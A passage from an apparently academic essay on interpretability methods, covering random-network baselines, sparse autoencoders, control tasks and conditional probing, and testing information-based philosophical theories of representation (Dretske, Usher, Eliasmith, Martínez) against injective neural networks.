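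Wieting and Kiela (2019), in *No Training Required*, tested random sentence encoders that started from trained word embeddings. They combined the embeddings of a sentence's words into a single vector of 4,096 numbers in three ways. They multiplied each embedding by a random matrix and pooled the results, used a random LSTM, or used an echo state network, a random recurrent network whose memory of earlier words fades. They trained only a linear classifier on top. Over ten tasks, such as judging the sentiment of a review, the best random encoder for each task was on average 1.7 points behind InferSent, which was trained on a large set of labelled sentence pairs. It was 0.4 points ahead of SkipThought, which had taken about a month to train, although older word embeddings put SkipThought at a disadvantage.

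They also ran probes for specific properties, and the results show where random networks fall short.

| Property | Random matrix | Echo state network | InferSent | SkipThought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which of 1,000 words the sentence contains | 97.1% | 92.4% | 93.5% | 79.9% |
| Tense of the main verb | 86.3% | 86.6% | 86.8% | 90.2% |
| Whether two adjacent words have been swapped | 49.8% | 62.9% | 57.3% | 69.4% |

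The random matrix is best at identifying the words in a sentence but does no better than chance on word order. Its output contains no information about order because pooling gives the same result for any arrangement of the words, so the encoder isn't injective on sentences. The echo state network processes words in sequence and retains some information about their order, but that information is easier to decode from SkipThought's states.

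Li and colleagues included an untrained network in their Othello experiments. Before training, 93% of the network's predicted moves were illegal, compared with 0.01% after training on randomly generated legal games. The table shows the error rates of seventh-layer probes that classified tiles as empty, black or white.

| Probe | Untrained | Trained on championship games | Trained on random legal games |
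|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 28.7% | 23.8% | 22.2% |
| With a hidden layer | 26.2% | 11.4% | 1.7% |

A probe on the untrained network does much better than always guessing "empty", which gives an error rate of 47%, but it can do so just by detecting which tiles appear in the list of moves. Li and colleagues point out that whether a tile is occupied is a linear function of the moves, because players never remove a disc. The colours are much harder to recover, because any later move may flip a disc.

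With the better probe, the network trained on random legal games beats the untrained one by nearly 25 points, which is strong evidence that training made the board easier to read. With a linear probe, the gap is only about 6 points, and Li and colleagues call the improvement "marginal". The two networks can look similar or very different depending on the probe, even if both contain all the information about the board.

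### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

A probe can only look for a property that someone has chosen in advance. Many researchers now use sparse autoencoders to find features without specifying them first. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to copy a layer state through a much wider hidden layer, whose units are called latents. Only a few latents may be active at once. Researchers hope that each latent will correspond to one concept, such as a place or a kind of sentence.

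Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested whether the usual measures of success depend on the network having learned anything. They used Pythia, a family of language models whose developers released the random starting weights as well as the final ones. The models they chose ranged from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained autoencoders with 64 times as many latents as the state has numbers, allowing 32 to be active at a time, on five versions of each model:

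- the trained model
- the model with its original starting weights
- the model with every weight matrix replaced by random numbers of the same mean and variance
- the same, but with the trained embeddings left in place
- a control, in which the trained model received fresh random noise in place of a token's embedding each time the token occurred

They sampled 100 latents from each autoencoder and scored them with a standard automatic method. A language model, Llama 3.1 70B, is given passages in which a latent is active and writes an explanation, such as "nouns and phrases related to economic concepts". It is then given passages with certain tokens marked, and uses the explanation to predict whether the marked tokens are the ones that activate the latent. The latent counts as interpretable if the model does this well.

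In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control scored near chance. The autoencoders also reconstructed the states of the trained and random networks about equally well. The random versions scored worse in the smallest models, but the gap narrowed as the models grew. Heap and colleagues got similar results when they trained some of the autoencoders on ten times as much text.

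Latents in a randomised model can get high scores partly because some of them detect a token regardless of its meaning. A language model can easily describe such a latent and predict where it will be active. In a model with every weight randomised, one latent in layer 20 responded to the token "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark". Another, in layer 4, responded to "Christian" in "Hans Christian Anderson" and "Christian leaders".

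For each latent, Heap and colleagues took the passages that activated it most and calculated the entropy of its activation across different tokens. A latent that responds only to "papers" has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that responds equally to eight different tokens has 3 bits. The average entropy rose with depth in the trained models, but in the random models it was generally lower and didn't rise. This fits the idea that later layers of a trained model respond to something more abstract than single tokens.

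Latents that responded to many different tokens generally got poor scores in the random models, but in the trained model some such latents still had an explanation that fitted. Researchers hope to find latents like these, but we can't tell from a high average score whether there are any.

Heap and colleagues suggest two reasons why random networks have sparse features. First, the features may already be in the text. Suppose the input x equals D·z, where z is a long list of features, most of them zero, and D is a matrix that maps z into fewer dimensions. A random layer W turns x into (W·D)·z, which is the same sparse list multiplied by a different matrix, so an autoencoder can still recover it. Second, random layers may make their inputs sparser. Heap and colleagues found some support for both explanations in experiments with toy data, and they leave open which matters more in real models.

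Heap and colleagues tested one family of models on one collection of text, and they don't claim that autoencoders find nothing extra in trained networks. One common measure also can't be used for this comparison. It checks how much worse a model's predictions become when the autoencoder's reconstruction is put back into the model, which only makes sense for a trained model because a random one predicts very badly with or without the reconstruction. Unlike the other measures, it depends on what the rest of the network does with the state.

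Two earlier studies that Heap and colleagues discuss did find clear differences between trained and random networks. Bricken and colleagues (2023) found that automatic interpretability scores separated trained from random single-layer transformers, which agrees with the larger gap Heap and colleagues saw in their smallest models. Karvonen and colleagues (2024) trained autoencoders on networks that read chess games and found much more meaningful structure in the trained networks than in the random ones. Heap and colleagues suggest that language suits random networks because many concepts are rare and closely tied to particular words. A chess idea such as a knight fork, in which a knight attacks two pieces at once, needn't be rare, and no single move in the record marks it.

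The Othello results follow the same pattern. Probes on a random network do well when the property depends on which tokens are present, and badly when it depends on how they combine. A random baseline therefore matters most for language, where these two kinds of property are easy to confuse.

### When training makes a label harder to read

The comparison can even favour the random network. Ketha and Ramaswamy (2026), in *On the Dynamics & Transferability of Latent Generalization during Memorization*, trained image classifiers on data with deliberately corrupted labels. At 80% corruption, each label had an 80% chance of being replaced by one drawn at random from all the classes, including the correct one. With ten classes, about 28% of the labels were still correct, and each wrong class appeared about 8% of the time. The correct label was therefore still the most common one for each kind of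 image, but a network that fitted its training data perfectly would mostly memorise wrong labels.

They then probed the layers using the same corrupted labels, and tested the probes on new images with correct labels. One probe found the directions in which the states of each class varied most, and assigned a new state to the class whose directions fitted it best. Ketha and Ramaswamy proved that this probe is quadratic, meaning it uses the squares and products of the numbers in the state. They also designed a linear probe with a single direction for each class.

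They compared trained and untrained versions of seven combinations of network and data set, using the best layer in each case. When few labels were wrong, both probes always did better on the trained network. At 80% label corruption, the quadratic probe did better on the untrained network in three of the seven combinations. The linear probe did so in one, AlexNet with Tiny ImageNet, a collection of small photographs. For that combination, the quadratic probe already did better on the untrained network at 60% corruption.

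The quadratic probe did better on the early layers of an untrained ResNet-18 than the network itself ever did while training on heavily corrupted labels. This probably has something to do with the size of those layers, which have 16,384 numbers each. Ketha and Ramaswamy suggest this explanation, and found that the probe usually did best on the largest layers.

If the layers are injective, the hidden states of the trained and untrained networks carry the same information about what the images show. Training on wrong labels still made the correct labels harder for a probe to read. The gap in probe accuracy between a trained and an untrained network can therefore be negative, so it doesn't measure how much training has added.

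### Control tasks

Comparing against an untrained network measures what the weights contribute. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) instead measures how much the probe contributes, using a control task that gives every distinct word a random part-of-speech label, with roughly the same frequencies as the real labels. Each word keeps its label wherever it appears, so "love" might always be a preposition. Because the labels follow no pattern, a probe can only learn them by memorising each word's label. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

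The test used ELMo, a language model with two LSTM layers on top of an embedding layer. The table gives results for the first LSTM layer.

| Probe | Part of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes perform almost equally well on the real task, but the one with 1,000 hidden units can also memorise nearly any label for each word. Its success is therefore weak evidence of how ELMo represents parts of speech. Dropout, the most common way of restraining a probe, didn't reliably help.

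Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their order. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on the first LSTM layer than on the second (97.2% against 96.6%) but less selective (26.0 against 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the word is easier to identify from the first layer, which helps a probe with any task that depends on the word.

If probing aims to estimate mutual information, as Pimentel and colleagues hold, a probe's ability to memorise is no reason to reject it. Each control label is a function of the word, so a state that identifies the word carries all the information about the label. The probe stores which label goes with each word, but it has to get the word from the state.

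*Probing via Prompting* (2022) shows how control tasks can mislead. Its prompt-based probe scored 74.48% on a control task for part of speech, only 19.80 points below its score on the real task. By this measure it was the least selective probe in the comparison, although another of the paper's tests indicated the opposite. The paper attributes the conflict to the assumption that random labels can't be in the representation, so a probe that predicts them well must have learned them itself.

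Other controls randomise the states instead of the labels. According to *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, the two kinds of control are equivalent in theory and in experiments, so randomising the states doesn't avoid the objection.

These objections are correct about mutual information, but Hewitt and Liang were asking a different question. High selectivity shows that a probe of a certain kind learns the real labels much more easily than arbitrary ones. *Understanding AI from the Inside* says it also indicates that the representation "genuinely encodes the target property", which is too strong unless "encodes" means "makes easy to learn". High selectivity doesn't replace the untrained baseline either, and Hewitt and Liang offered selectivity as an addition to it.

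A control task also guards against only one shortcut, and memorising words isn't always the most likely one. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict which hidden states from a model's written reasoning will work when copied into another run. States from early in the reasoning work more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting a state's position. One control therefore gives every state at the same position the same random label, and another shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. In the study's main layers, all 50 probes beat the second control, so position alone can't explain their success. The average margin in AUC was about 0.26 in a Qwen model and 0.28 in a Llama model.

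### Probing beyond a baseline

Subtracting a baseline's score from a probe's can mislead when the state and the baseline contain different information. For example, a state might encode whether an ambiguous word like "love" is a noun or a verb in a particular sentence, but nothing about unambiguous words like "the" or "cheese". A probe on this state would score lower than a baseline given only the word, because most words aren't ambiguous. The difference would be negative, even though the state contains exactly the information that the word alone lacks.

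Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, solve this by giving one probe the baseline and the state, and the other the baseline with zeros in place of the state. The difference between their scores measures what the state adds to the baseline.

They used conditional probing to revisit the layers of ELMo, with the embedding layer as the baseline and linear probes for part of speech. With ordinary subtraction, the first LSTM layer had 0.20 bits more than the baseline and the second had 0.16 bits more. With conditional probing, the figures were 0.22 and 0.20, so about half of the apparent decline came from the second layer making the word itself harder to read. In RoBERTa, a twelve-layer model similar to BERT, the part-of-speech information that the embedding lacked stayed readable far into the network, and only the information already in the embedding faded. Conditional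 probing did not change the trends for sentiment or for the names of people and places.

Under Shannon's definition, comparing layers this way would be pointless, because injective layers all add the same amount of information to what the word provides. Pimentel and colleagues objected to probing for this reason, but Hewitt and colleagues conclude that "estimating mutual information is not the goal of probing". They point out that an encrypted document carries as much information about its topic as the original, but the original is more useful because it doesn't need decrypting.

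Two other measures also account for how hard it is to extract the labels from the states. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, count the bits needed to send the labels to someone who has the states, including the bits needed to learn the probe. For part of speech, a version of ELMo with random layers above its trained embeddings scored 95.7%, close to the trained model's 97.8%, but sending the labels took about 294,000 bits, compared with 192,000 for the trained model. Usable information, which Hewitt and colleagues adopt, is the reduction in uncertainty that the best decoder of a chosen kind can achieve. For logistic regression on the two-input network, the usable information about XOR is 0 bits in the state x1 + 0.5·x2 and 1 bit after further layers turn it into 2·XOR + x1, although the Shannon information is 1 bit in both states.

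## Philosophical theories that rest on information alone

Usable information depends on which decoders we allow. Several philosophers have tried to explain what a mental state represents without mentioning decoders, relying mainly on the probabilities that connect the state to things in the world. They had animals and people in mind, but their rules apply to any system with inputs and internal states. In an injective network, we can calculate every probability these rules require.

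### Dretske's definition of information

The philosopher Fred Dretske wanted a definition of the information in a single signal, such as one reading of a fuel gauge, rather than an average over many signals. According to Dretske (1983), in *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, a signal r carries the information that s is F if and only if:

P(s is F | r, k) = 1, while P(s is F | k) < 1

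Here s is an object or situation, F is a property it may have, and k is what the receiver already knows. A gauge carries the information that there is fuel in the tank if the reading makes this certain and it was not certain before.

Dretske gives three reasons for requiring certainty. First, if a probability of 0.9 were enough, a signal could carry the information that s is F and the information that s is G, each with probability 0.91, without carrying the information that s is both. Second, information could be lost along a chain. If C makes B 91% likely and B makes A 91% likely, C may make A only 83% likely, although each link meets the threshold. Dretske calls the rule against such losses the xerox principle, because a copy of a copy should still carry the information in the original. Third, someone who draws a ball from a bag of 94 red and 6 white balls does not know that it is red,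 so 94% seems too low for information as well.

Suppose the two-input network is in the state t = 0.5. Only the input (0,1) gives this state, so it is certain that x1 is 0, x2 is 1 and XOR is 1. Of the sixteen yes-or-no properties of the input, eight hold for (0,1), and one of those holds for every input. The state carries the information that each of the other seven holds. By the xerox principle, the state of any later layer that gives each input a different state also carries this information. An injective network with random weights meets the definition in the same way, so training makes no difference.

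This alone is not an objection to Dretske, who expects signals to carry many pieces of information at once. For example, a signal that carries the information that something is a square also carries the information that it is a rectangle.

His definition also removes a lot of pervasive correlation, because it requires a lawful connection between the signal and the fact, not a coincidence. If one person happens to dial a number whenever a second person dials another, the ringing of the phone that the second person calls carries no information about the first person. Similarly, a layer state carries no information about the coin flip that labelled its photograph, because no law connects the picture to the coin. The definition also excludes most worldly properties, such as a user's age, because the input makes them likely but not certain. Only the input-fixed properties remain, and every injective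 layer carries information about all of them.

Critics have usually complained that certainty is too hard to reach. Eliasmith (2005), in *A new perspective on representational problems*, points out that the probabilities neuroscientists measure are never exactly 1, so no measured neural response would carry information. *Probability and information*, a comment on Dretske's theory, objects that we constantly use information to convey partial beliefs. Dretske replies to such worries that we always treat some conditions as fixed. When we ask what a voltmeter's needle indicates, we ignore the chance that its spring will suddenly turn soft. In a deterministic network, we only have to assume that the computer calculates correctly, so certainty is easy to reach.

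### Keeping only the most specific fact

Dretske picks out one fact from the many that a signal carries by distinguishing two ways of carrying a fact. He does this in the book that the *Précis* summarises, part of which was reprinted as *Sensation and Perception* (Dretske, 1981). A signal carries the fact that s is F in digital form if it carries no more specific information about s, and in analog form if it does. The sentence "The cup has coffee in it" carries this fact in digital form. A photograph of the cup carries it in analog form, because the photograph also shows how much coffee there is and the cup's shape.

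His main example is a speedometer connected to a device that plays one of four tones. The speed can be any whole number from 0 to 99 miles per hour, all equally likely, so the needle carries about 6.6 bits. The tones correspond to the ranges 0–14, 15–24, 25–49 and 50–99, roughly those of the four gears. The third tone narrows the speed to 25 of the 100 values, which is 2 bits of information. Averaged over all speeds, the tones carry about 1.74 bits. The device discards most of the information, which lets it treat 32 and 43 miles per hour as the same.

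Dretske argues that this loss makes classification possible. He contrasts the tones with a buzzer that sounds only when a scene exactly matches a stored picture. The buzzer carries all the information in the picture, so it classifies nothing. A program that recognises the letter A has to ignore the size, angle and typeface of each particular A. If a computer could only pass along the information it received, Dretske writes, it would be "merely a sophisticated transducer". A child learning to recognise daffodils may already see them more sharply than her short-sighted teacher. She needs a new way of coding the information that discards most of it.

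This does not happen at any layer of an injective network. The most specific fact that the state t = 0.5 carries about the input is that the input is (0,1). Later layers compute 2·XOR + x1, which gives a state of 2, and the most specific fact this state carries is still that the input is (0,1). Both states are like the buzzer. Under Dretske's definition, the network has not classified its input in either layer, even though a single threshold on 2·XOR + x1 gives the right XOR for every input.

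We could reply that the conversion happens at the output. After "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy", a language model's software prints "dog" whatever passage came before, although the model's states still identify the passage. The printed word doesn't carry that information, much as the tone doesn't carry the exact speed. This fits Dretske's definition, but all of the classification would then happen when the software chooses a word. Every layer that helped make "dog" the most likely word would count only as a stage of perception.

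Dretske defines digital form relative to an object s, but this does not help either. Suppose s is one tile of the Othello board, and we consider only whether it is empty, black or white. The most specific fact of this kind might be that the tile is black, and a layer state would carry that fact in digital form. But every injective layer would do this for every tile, even in an untrained network.

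Dretske relies on causes as well as probabilities to explain how a child acquires a concept. Everything that the child learns to call water contains oxygen, so every signal that carries the information that something is water also carries the information that it contains oxygen. Dretske thinks the child has still learned the concept of water rather than oxygen, and suggests testing this with rust or air, which contain oxygen but don't make the child respond. On his account, the concept depends on which properties of the signal cause the response. This answer could also separate XOR from x1 in a network.

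### Theories based on the strongest dependence

Later theories drop the requirement of certainty and compare probabilities instead. Usher (2001), in *A Statistical Referential Theory of Content*, proposed that a concept represents the class of objects most likely to have caused it, as measured by mutual information. Artiga and Sebastián, in *Informational Theories of Content and Mental Representation*, write the proposal as two conditions. A state R represents S if:

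1. P(R | S) > P(R | S′) for every other candidate S′
2. P(S | R) > P(S | R′) for every other state R′

Suppose one group of neurons fires for dogs and sometimes for wolves or fat cats. By the first condition, the group represents dogs if dogs make it fire more reliably than anything else does. The second condition rules out a different group that fires for all mammals, since its firing is weaker evidence of a dog. Eliasmith defends a similar view, the statistical dependence hypothesis, which also requires a causal connection between the state and what it represents.

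For the state t = 0.5, the first condition gives these results:

| Candidate S | P(t = 0.5 given S) | Information about S in bits |
|---|---|---|
| The input is (0,1) | 1 | 2 |
| XOR is 1 | 1/2 | 1 |
| x1 is 0 | 1/2 | 1 |
| At least one input is 1 | 1/3 | 0.42 |

The last column is log₂ [P(t = 0.5 | S) / P(t = 0.5)], where P(t = 0.5) = ¼. The exact input scores highest, as it would in any injective network, because each state then occurs for only one input. If there are a thousand equally likely photographs of dogs, the state produced by one of them has probability 1 given that photograph and 1/1,000 given a dog. A candidate's score rises as it narrows toward the exact input.

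The second condition compares states. Within one layer, a single state meets it, because only t = 0.5 makes the input (0,1) certain. But the corresponding state in every other injective layer also makes that input certain, so the states tie when we compare across layers. Artiga and Sebastián raise a related objection about brains. If the visual and auditory systems both represent the path of a moving object, the strict inequality allows at most one of them to do so. In an injective network, the strict inequality implies that no layer represents the input, while allowing ties implies that every layer represents the whole input.

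The same thing happens with averages. A layer state T depends on any property Y only by way of the input X, so the data processing inequality gives:

I(T;Y) ≤ I(T;X)

The state depends at least as strongly on the whole input as on any property. This also holds for networks that lose information or add noise, and for brains, if X is everything that reaches the senses. Artiga and Sebastián reach a similar conclusion by a different route. Neuroscientists usually say that the fusiform face area represents faces. But its activity will normally depend more strongly on activity in earlier visual areas than on faces, so the strongest-dependence rule would imply that it represents those areas.

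### Whether normalising helps

The whole input has an unfair advantage if we count bits, since it has the most bits to share. We can try to correct for this by dividing the mutual information by an entropy:

| Property | I(T;Y) | Divided by H(Y) | Divided by H(T) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole input | 2 bits | 1 | 1 |
| XOR | 1 bit | 1 | 0.5 |
| x1 | 1 bit | 1 | 0.5 |
| Whether at least one input is 1 | 0.81 bits | 1 | 0.41 |

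Dividing the mutual information by the entropy of the property gives every property fixed by the input a score of 1, so the score doesn't distinguish between them. Dividing by the entropy of the state gives H(Y)/H(X), where Y is the property and X is the input, and this is again highest for the whole input. Dividing by the joint entropy of the state and the property gives the same result, because the state fixes the property. These scores depend only on the property and on how often each input occurs, so they are the same for every injective layer.

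Normalising does help in a network that loses information. Suppose the state is x1 + x2 and we divide mutual information by joint entropy. The number of inputs that are on then scores 1, the whole input 0.75, XOR 0.67 and x1 0.25. The rule therefore picks the number of inputs that are on, which is what the state keeps. So strongest-dependence theories can give sensible answers, but only when the state has lost information about the input.

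Another option is to remove the input from the list of candidates. Eliasmith suggests that a state cannot represent anything that an internal computation connects to it, which is meant to rule out earlier stages of processing in the brain. Artiga and Sebastián object that this rules out too much, because some brain states represent other states of the brain or body, and too little, because light striking the eye would remain on the list. Robert Rupert, whom they also discuss, limits the candidates to natural kinds, such as species.

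Injective layers will all give the same ranking, whatever list we choose. If S is anything outside the network that affects T only through X, then I(T;S) = I(X;S). If dogs came first in a list of animals, they would come first at every injective layer from first to last, even in an untrained network, so it would be better to say that the input is evidence of dogs.

*Neurosemantics and categories* (Eliasmith, 2005) offers another way to choose between properties. We can decode many variables from the same group of neurons, and Eliasmith proposes that the neurons represent the variable of which all the others are functions. If we can decode both an object's position and the square of its position, the neurons represent position. In the two-input network, XOR, x1 and x2 are all functions of the whole input, so this rule again selects the whole input. It equally selects any relabelling of the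 whole input, such as t or 2·XOR + x1. Eliasmith recognises that such ties are possible and breaks them by choosing the variable whose units belong to a useful scientific theory. This is sensible for a neuroscientist, but it relies on facts about our theories rather than facts about statistical dependence.

### Theories based on changes in probability

A signal doesn't have to represent only one thing. Brian Skyrms in 2010 and Andrea Scarantino in 2015 developed accounts in which the information in a signal consists of the changes it makes to the probabilities of many states of the world. Mann (2025), in *Quantifying information in structural representations*, sets out the quantities, which he traces to Skyrms. The information that a signal y carries about an outcome x is:

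log₂ [P(x | y) / P(x)]

In Mann's example, a light turns green whenever a fair coin lands heads and red whenever it lands tails. A green light raises the probability of heads from ½ to 1, so it carries log₂(1/½) = 1 bit of information about heads. Averaging this quantity over the outcomes, weighted by their probabilities given the signal, gives the signal's relative entropy. Averaging the relative entropy over all signals gives the mutual information.

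We can list the changes for the input (0,1) in three versions of the small network:

| Outcome | Probability before | After t = 0.5 | After 2·XOR + x1 = 2 | After x1 + x2 = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input is (0,1) | 1/4 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Input is (1,0) | 1/4 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |
| XOR is 1 | 1/2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| x1 is 0 | 1/2 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |

The first two networks give identical lists, and adding more outcomes would not separate them. If a layer is injective, the layer has the state t(x) exactly when the input is x, so for any outcome S:

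P(S | T = t(x)) = P(S | X = x)

This equation covers properties of the world as well as properties fixed by the input, provided they affect the state only through the input. If a writer is 70% likely to be a student given their message, they are also 70% likely to be a student given any injective layer's state for that message. The list of probabilities can be very rich, but the message determines it, and it is the same for every injective layer. Only the third network, which has merged two inputs, gives a different list.

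Accounts like these include both XOR and x1, so there is no need to choose between them. This is a reasonable way to describe the information in a signal, but it is too inclusive to describe what a network has learned to represent, because it can't distinguish a trained network from an untrained one if both are injective.

The probabilities also depend on how often each input occurs. If x1 were 0 only one time in ten, the state t = 0.5 would carry 3.32 bits instead of 1 bit about x1 being 0, although the weights would be the same. Artiga and Sebastián make a similar complaint about strongest-dependence theories. They say that on these theories we could change what a frog's brain represents by killing some bees.

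They also argue that probability alone cannot explain why some states are representations at all, because anything with causes carries information about those causes. Isaac (2018) assigns content to signals from statistical correlations, but he assumes from the start an answer to why some states are representations.

### Pohl and colleagues' three measures

Pohl and colleagues combine several measures, and they add causal evidence that the brain uses the response. Their three information measures compare a neural response r, a feature of interest s and some other feature n:

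Sensitivity = I(s;r) / H(s)

Specificity = I(s;r) / H(r)

Invariance = 1 − I(n;r|s) / H(r|s)

Sensitivity, specificity and invariance all range from 0 to 1. Sensitivity is high if we can infer the feature from the response, and specificity is high if we can infer the response from the feature. Invariance is high if, once we know s, the other feature explains little of the remaining variation in the response. In their apple example, a response that represents ripeness should be the same for red and green apples that are equally ripe.

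Let r be the state of an injective layer, and let the input fix both s and n. The response then fixes s, so I(s;r) is H(s). It is also just a relabelling of the input X, so H(r) is H(X) and H(r|s) is H(X|s). And since the response fixes n, I(n;r|s) is H(n|s). Substituting these gives:

Sensitivity = H(s) / H(s) = 1

Specificity = H(s) / H(X)

Invariance = 1 − H(n|s) / H(X|s)

None of the three scores now depends on the response. In the two-input network, let s be XOR and n be x1. XOR has 1 bit of entropy and the input has 2, so the specificity is 0.5. Given XOR, the input has 1 bit of entropy left and x1 accounts for all of it, so the invariance is 0. The scores are 1, 0.5 and 0 for both t and 2·XOR + x1.

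A layer can have a high invariance to a feature only because the feature accounts for little of the variation within each class. Suppose that a data set contains 10,000 different photographs in ten equally common classes, and that half of each class was taken outdoors. Once we know the class, a photograph has 9.97 bits of entropy left, and whether it was taken outdoors accounts for 1 of them. Any injective layer therefore has an invariance of 0.90 to this feature, even though its state determines whether the photograph was taken outdoors.

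The measures do vary if the response loses information or contains noise. The table compares four responses in the two-input case, with XOR as the feature of interest and x1 as the other feature:

| Response | Sensitivity | Specificity | Invariance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injective state | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| x1 + x2 | 1 | 0.67 | 0 |
| XOR itself | 1 | 1 | 0/0 |
| XOR, flipped at random one time in ten | 0.53 | 0.53 | 1 |

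The invariance score is undefined for a response that copies XOR perfectly, because the response doesn't vary once we know XOR. A noisy copy scores 1, because the noise leaves some variation and x1 explains none of it.

Brains are more like the noisy copy. Pohl and colleagues expect specificity to fall short of 1 because neurons are noisy and because responses also change with arousal, motivation and mind wandering. Brains also lose information. In Dretske's example, when we see children at dusk or at the edge of vision, our experience may not include the colour of their clothes. And researchers usually record only some of the neurons in an area. The scores can therefore be informative about brains. For example, researchers disagree about whether part of the parietal cortex represents the number of items in a picture or a mixture of number and size, which depends on whether the representation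 is invariant to size. In an injective network, we would know without measuring that the state of a whole layer also carries the size.

Pohl and colleagues report that responses become more specific to complex features, and more invariant to simple ones, at later stages of perception. They attribute this to the brain disentangling object category from details such as orientation. An image classifier may do something similar, but if its layers are injective, the three scores will be the same at every layer. Disentangling changes how states are arranged in space, and entropy does not depend on that arrangement.

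In practice, the scores would probably still vary between layers, because researchers estimate them by fitting models that predict the feature from the response or the response from the feature. Like probe scores, these estimates are only lower bounds, so Pohl and colleagues warn that comparing two features can be misleading. They also describe an alternative score, which divides I(s;r) by the response's total information about the stimulus and so leaves out noise. This score is also the same for every injective layer, H(s)/H(s,n).

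They also say that their framework applies naturally to artificial neural networks. The causal part does, since it depends on whether later processes use the response, but the three information measures can't distinguish one injective layer from another.

### What defenders of information can say

The simplest defence is that information is necessary for representation but not sufficient. If two chess positions give a layer the same state, the state can't represent the difference between them. The constant information values in injective networks are consistent with this, but they mean that every layer meets the condition for every input-fixed property, so the rest of the theory must determine what each layer represents. *The physics of representation* (Poldrack, 2020) describes how neuroscientists use "representation" for almost any systematic relationship between neural activity and the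 world. That usage is harmless as long as nobody concludes from it that a state represents one thing rather than another.

A defender can also apply the theories to coarser variables. Usher describes noisy processing as normal for brains in *Comment on Ryder's SINBAD Neurosemantics* (2004), and his examples concern whether a cell responds, not its exact electrical state. Grouping the states of the small network by whether t lies between 0.25 and 1.25 gives a variable that carries 1 bit about XOR and none about x1. But we chose that grouping, and grouping by whether t is at least 1 would give 1 bit about x1 and none about XOR. Dretske's tones don't have this problem, because the device itself plays the same sound for 32 and 43 miles per hour. If a network has step units or merges states in some other way, its own mechanism determines the grouping. Otherwise, we need a reason to prefer one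 grouping, and the statistics of the exact states don't provide it. Noise raises the same problem, since an ordinary network has no noise level to measure.

Claims about single components are stronger. For example, the ReLU unit that made XOR readable by a linear probe outputs 1 only if both inputs are 1. It carries 0.81 bits about whether both inputs are 1, but only 0.31 bits about XOR and 0.31 bits about x1. Dividing the mutual information by the joint entropy gives a score of 1 for "both inputs are 1" and 0.41 for the whole input. The strongest-dependence rule therefore clearly selects "both inputs are 1", which is a reasonable answer. Other units in the same layer may carry the rest of the input, so the layer can be injective.

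Usher uses an experiment on monkeys to argue against theories that base a cell's content on its history. Researchers trained monkeys to sort pictures of cats and dogs, and some cells in the prefrontal cortex came to respond to cats. After the task changed, some of these cells responded to animals with long legs instead. Usher concludes that such a cell now represents long-legged animals, because its activity now correlates with them. Here information distinguishes between two possible contents, and the distinction reflects a change in the cell.

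This approach relies on the components losing information. The exact value of a single tanh unit almost always carries the whole input, so the theories fail again in tanh networks. The approach also assumes that we know which parts of the network to examine. Units are an obvious choice, but researchers also study directions in the space of states and the latents of sparse autoencoders, and choosing among these requires facts about how the network is built or how it works.

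Martínez (2025), in *The information-processing perspective on representation*, offers a more ambitious defence. He agrees that it is a mistake to look for a representation where there is most information. To find where the brain represents whether a scene contains a car, we might look for the group of neurons with the highest mutual information with the correct answer. By the data processing inequality, no later stage can beat the earliest one. Martínez instead proposes that representations are signals adapted to transmit information efficiently. Efficiency involves three costs:

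- rate, the number of bits that the signal uses
- distortion, the amount of error that matters for the task
- complexity, the difficulty of the computations that produce and read the signal

Information theory gives exact limits on the trade-off between rate and distortion. To report a fair coin toss without error, a signal needs 1 bit per toss. With an acceptable error rate of 11%, half a bit per toss is enough if the sender encodes many tosses together. Getting close to such a limit is difficult, so Martínez takes a signal's closeness to it as evidence that the signal is adapted for transmitting information. Mutual information alone is weak evidence of this, because any two variables that depend on each other have some.

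Rate and distortion can't vary between the layers of an injective network if we measure them by the exact states. The rate at every layer is the entropy of the whole input, so the small network uses 2 bits for XOR, though 1 would be enough. Distortion stays the same because the best possible decoder makes the same errors at every layer (none, for an input-fixed property). Complexity, the third measure, does vary, because a single threshold can read XOR perfectly from 2·XOR + x1 but not from t. Martínez makes the same point about the car, which a simpler decoder can read from later areas of the brain.

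Complexity is hard to define precisely, and Martínez says scientists rely on rules of thumb, such as counting free parameters or treating linear decoders as simpler than nonlinear ones. Still, complexity depends on how the states are arranged, which does not affect Shannon information.

Martínez's account also needs a goal. Without one, as he notes, any system counts as efficient for some measure of error, however strange. He thinks natural selection or some other kind of reinforcement must settle which errors matter, so he accepts that his theory involves biological functions. For a trained network, the obvious candidate is the loss function, the measure of error that training reduces. Martínez treats loss functions and the measures of error in his theory as versions of the same idea. An untrained network has no history of training, so his theory can distinguish it from a trained one even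 if their states carry the same information.

Even a good score on complexity would be fallible evidence. Martínez accepts that a linear decoder may recover a property from brain activity by chance, or for unrelated reasons, when nothing in the brain reads it that way. A threshold on 2·XOR + x1 gives the correct value of XOR whether or not the next layer contains anything that works like a threshold. To find out whether it does, we have to examine what the next layer does with the state.

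## Adding a test of use: what intervention experiments show

Changing a state and observing the effect on the output is one way to find out what later layers do with that state. This suggests adding a condition to the information-only criterion, so that a state represents a property only if it carries information about the property and later processing uses that information. The stricter rule seems to exclude many unwanted cases. For example, a language model's state at "lazy" still carries information about earlier text, even though the next word is "dog" regardless of that text.

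### What it takes for information to be used

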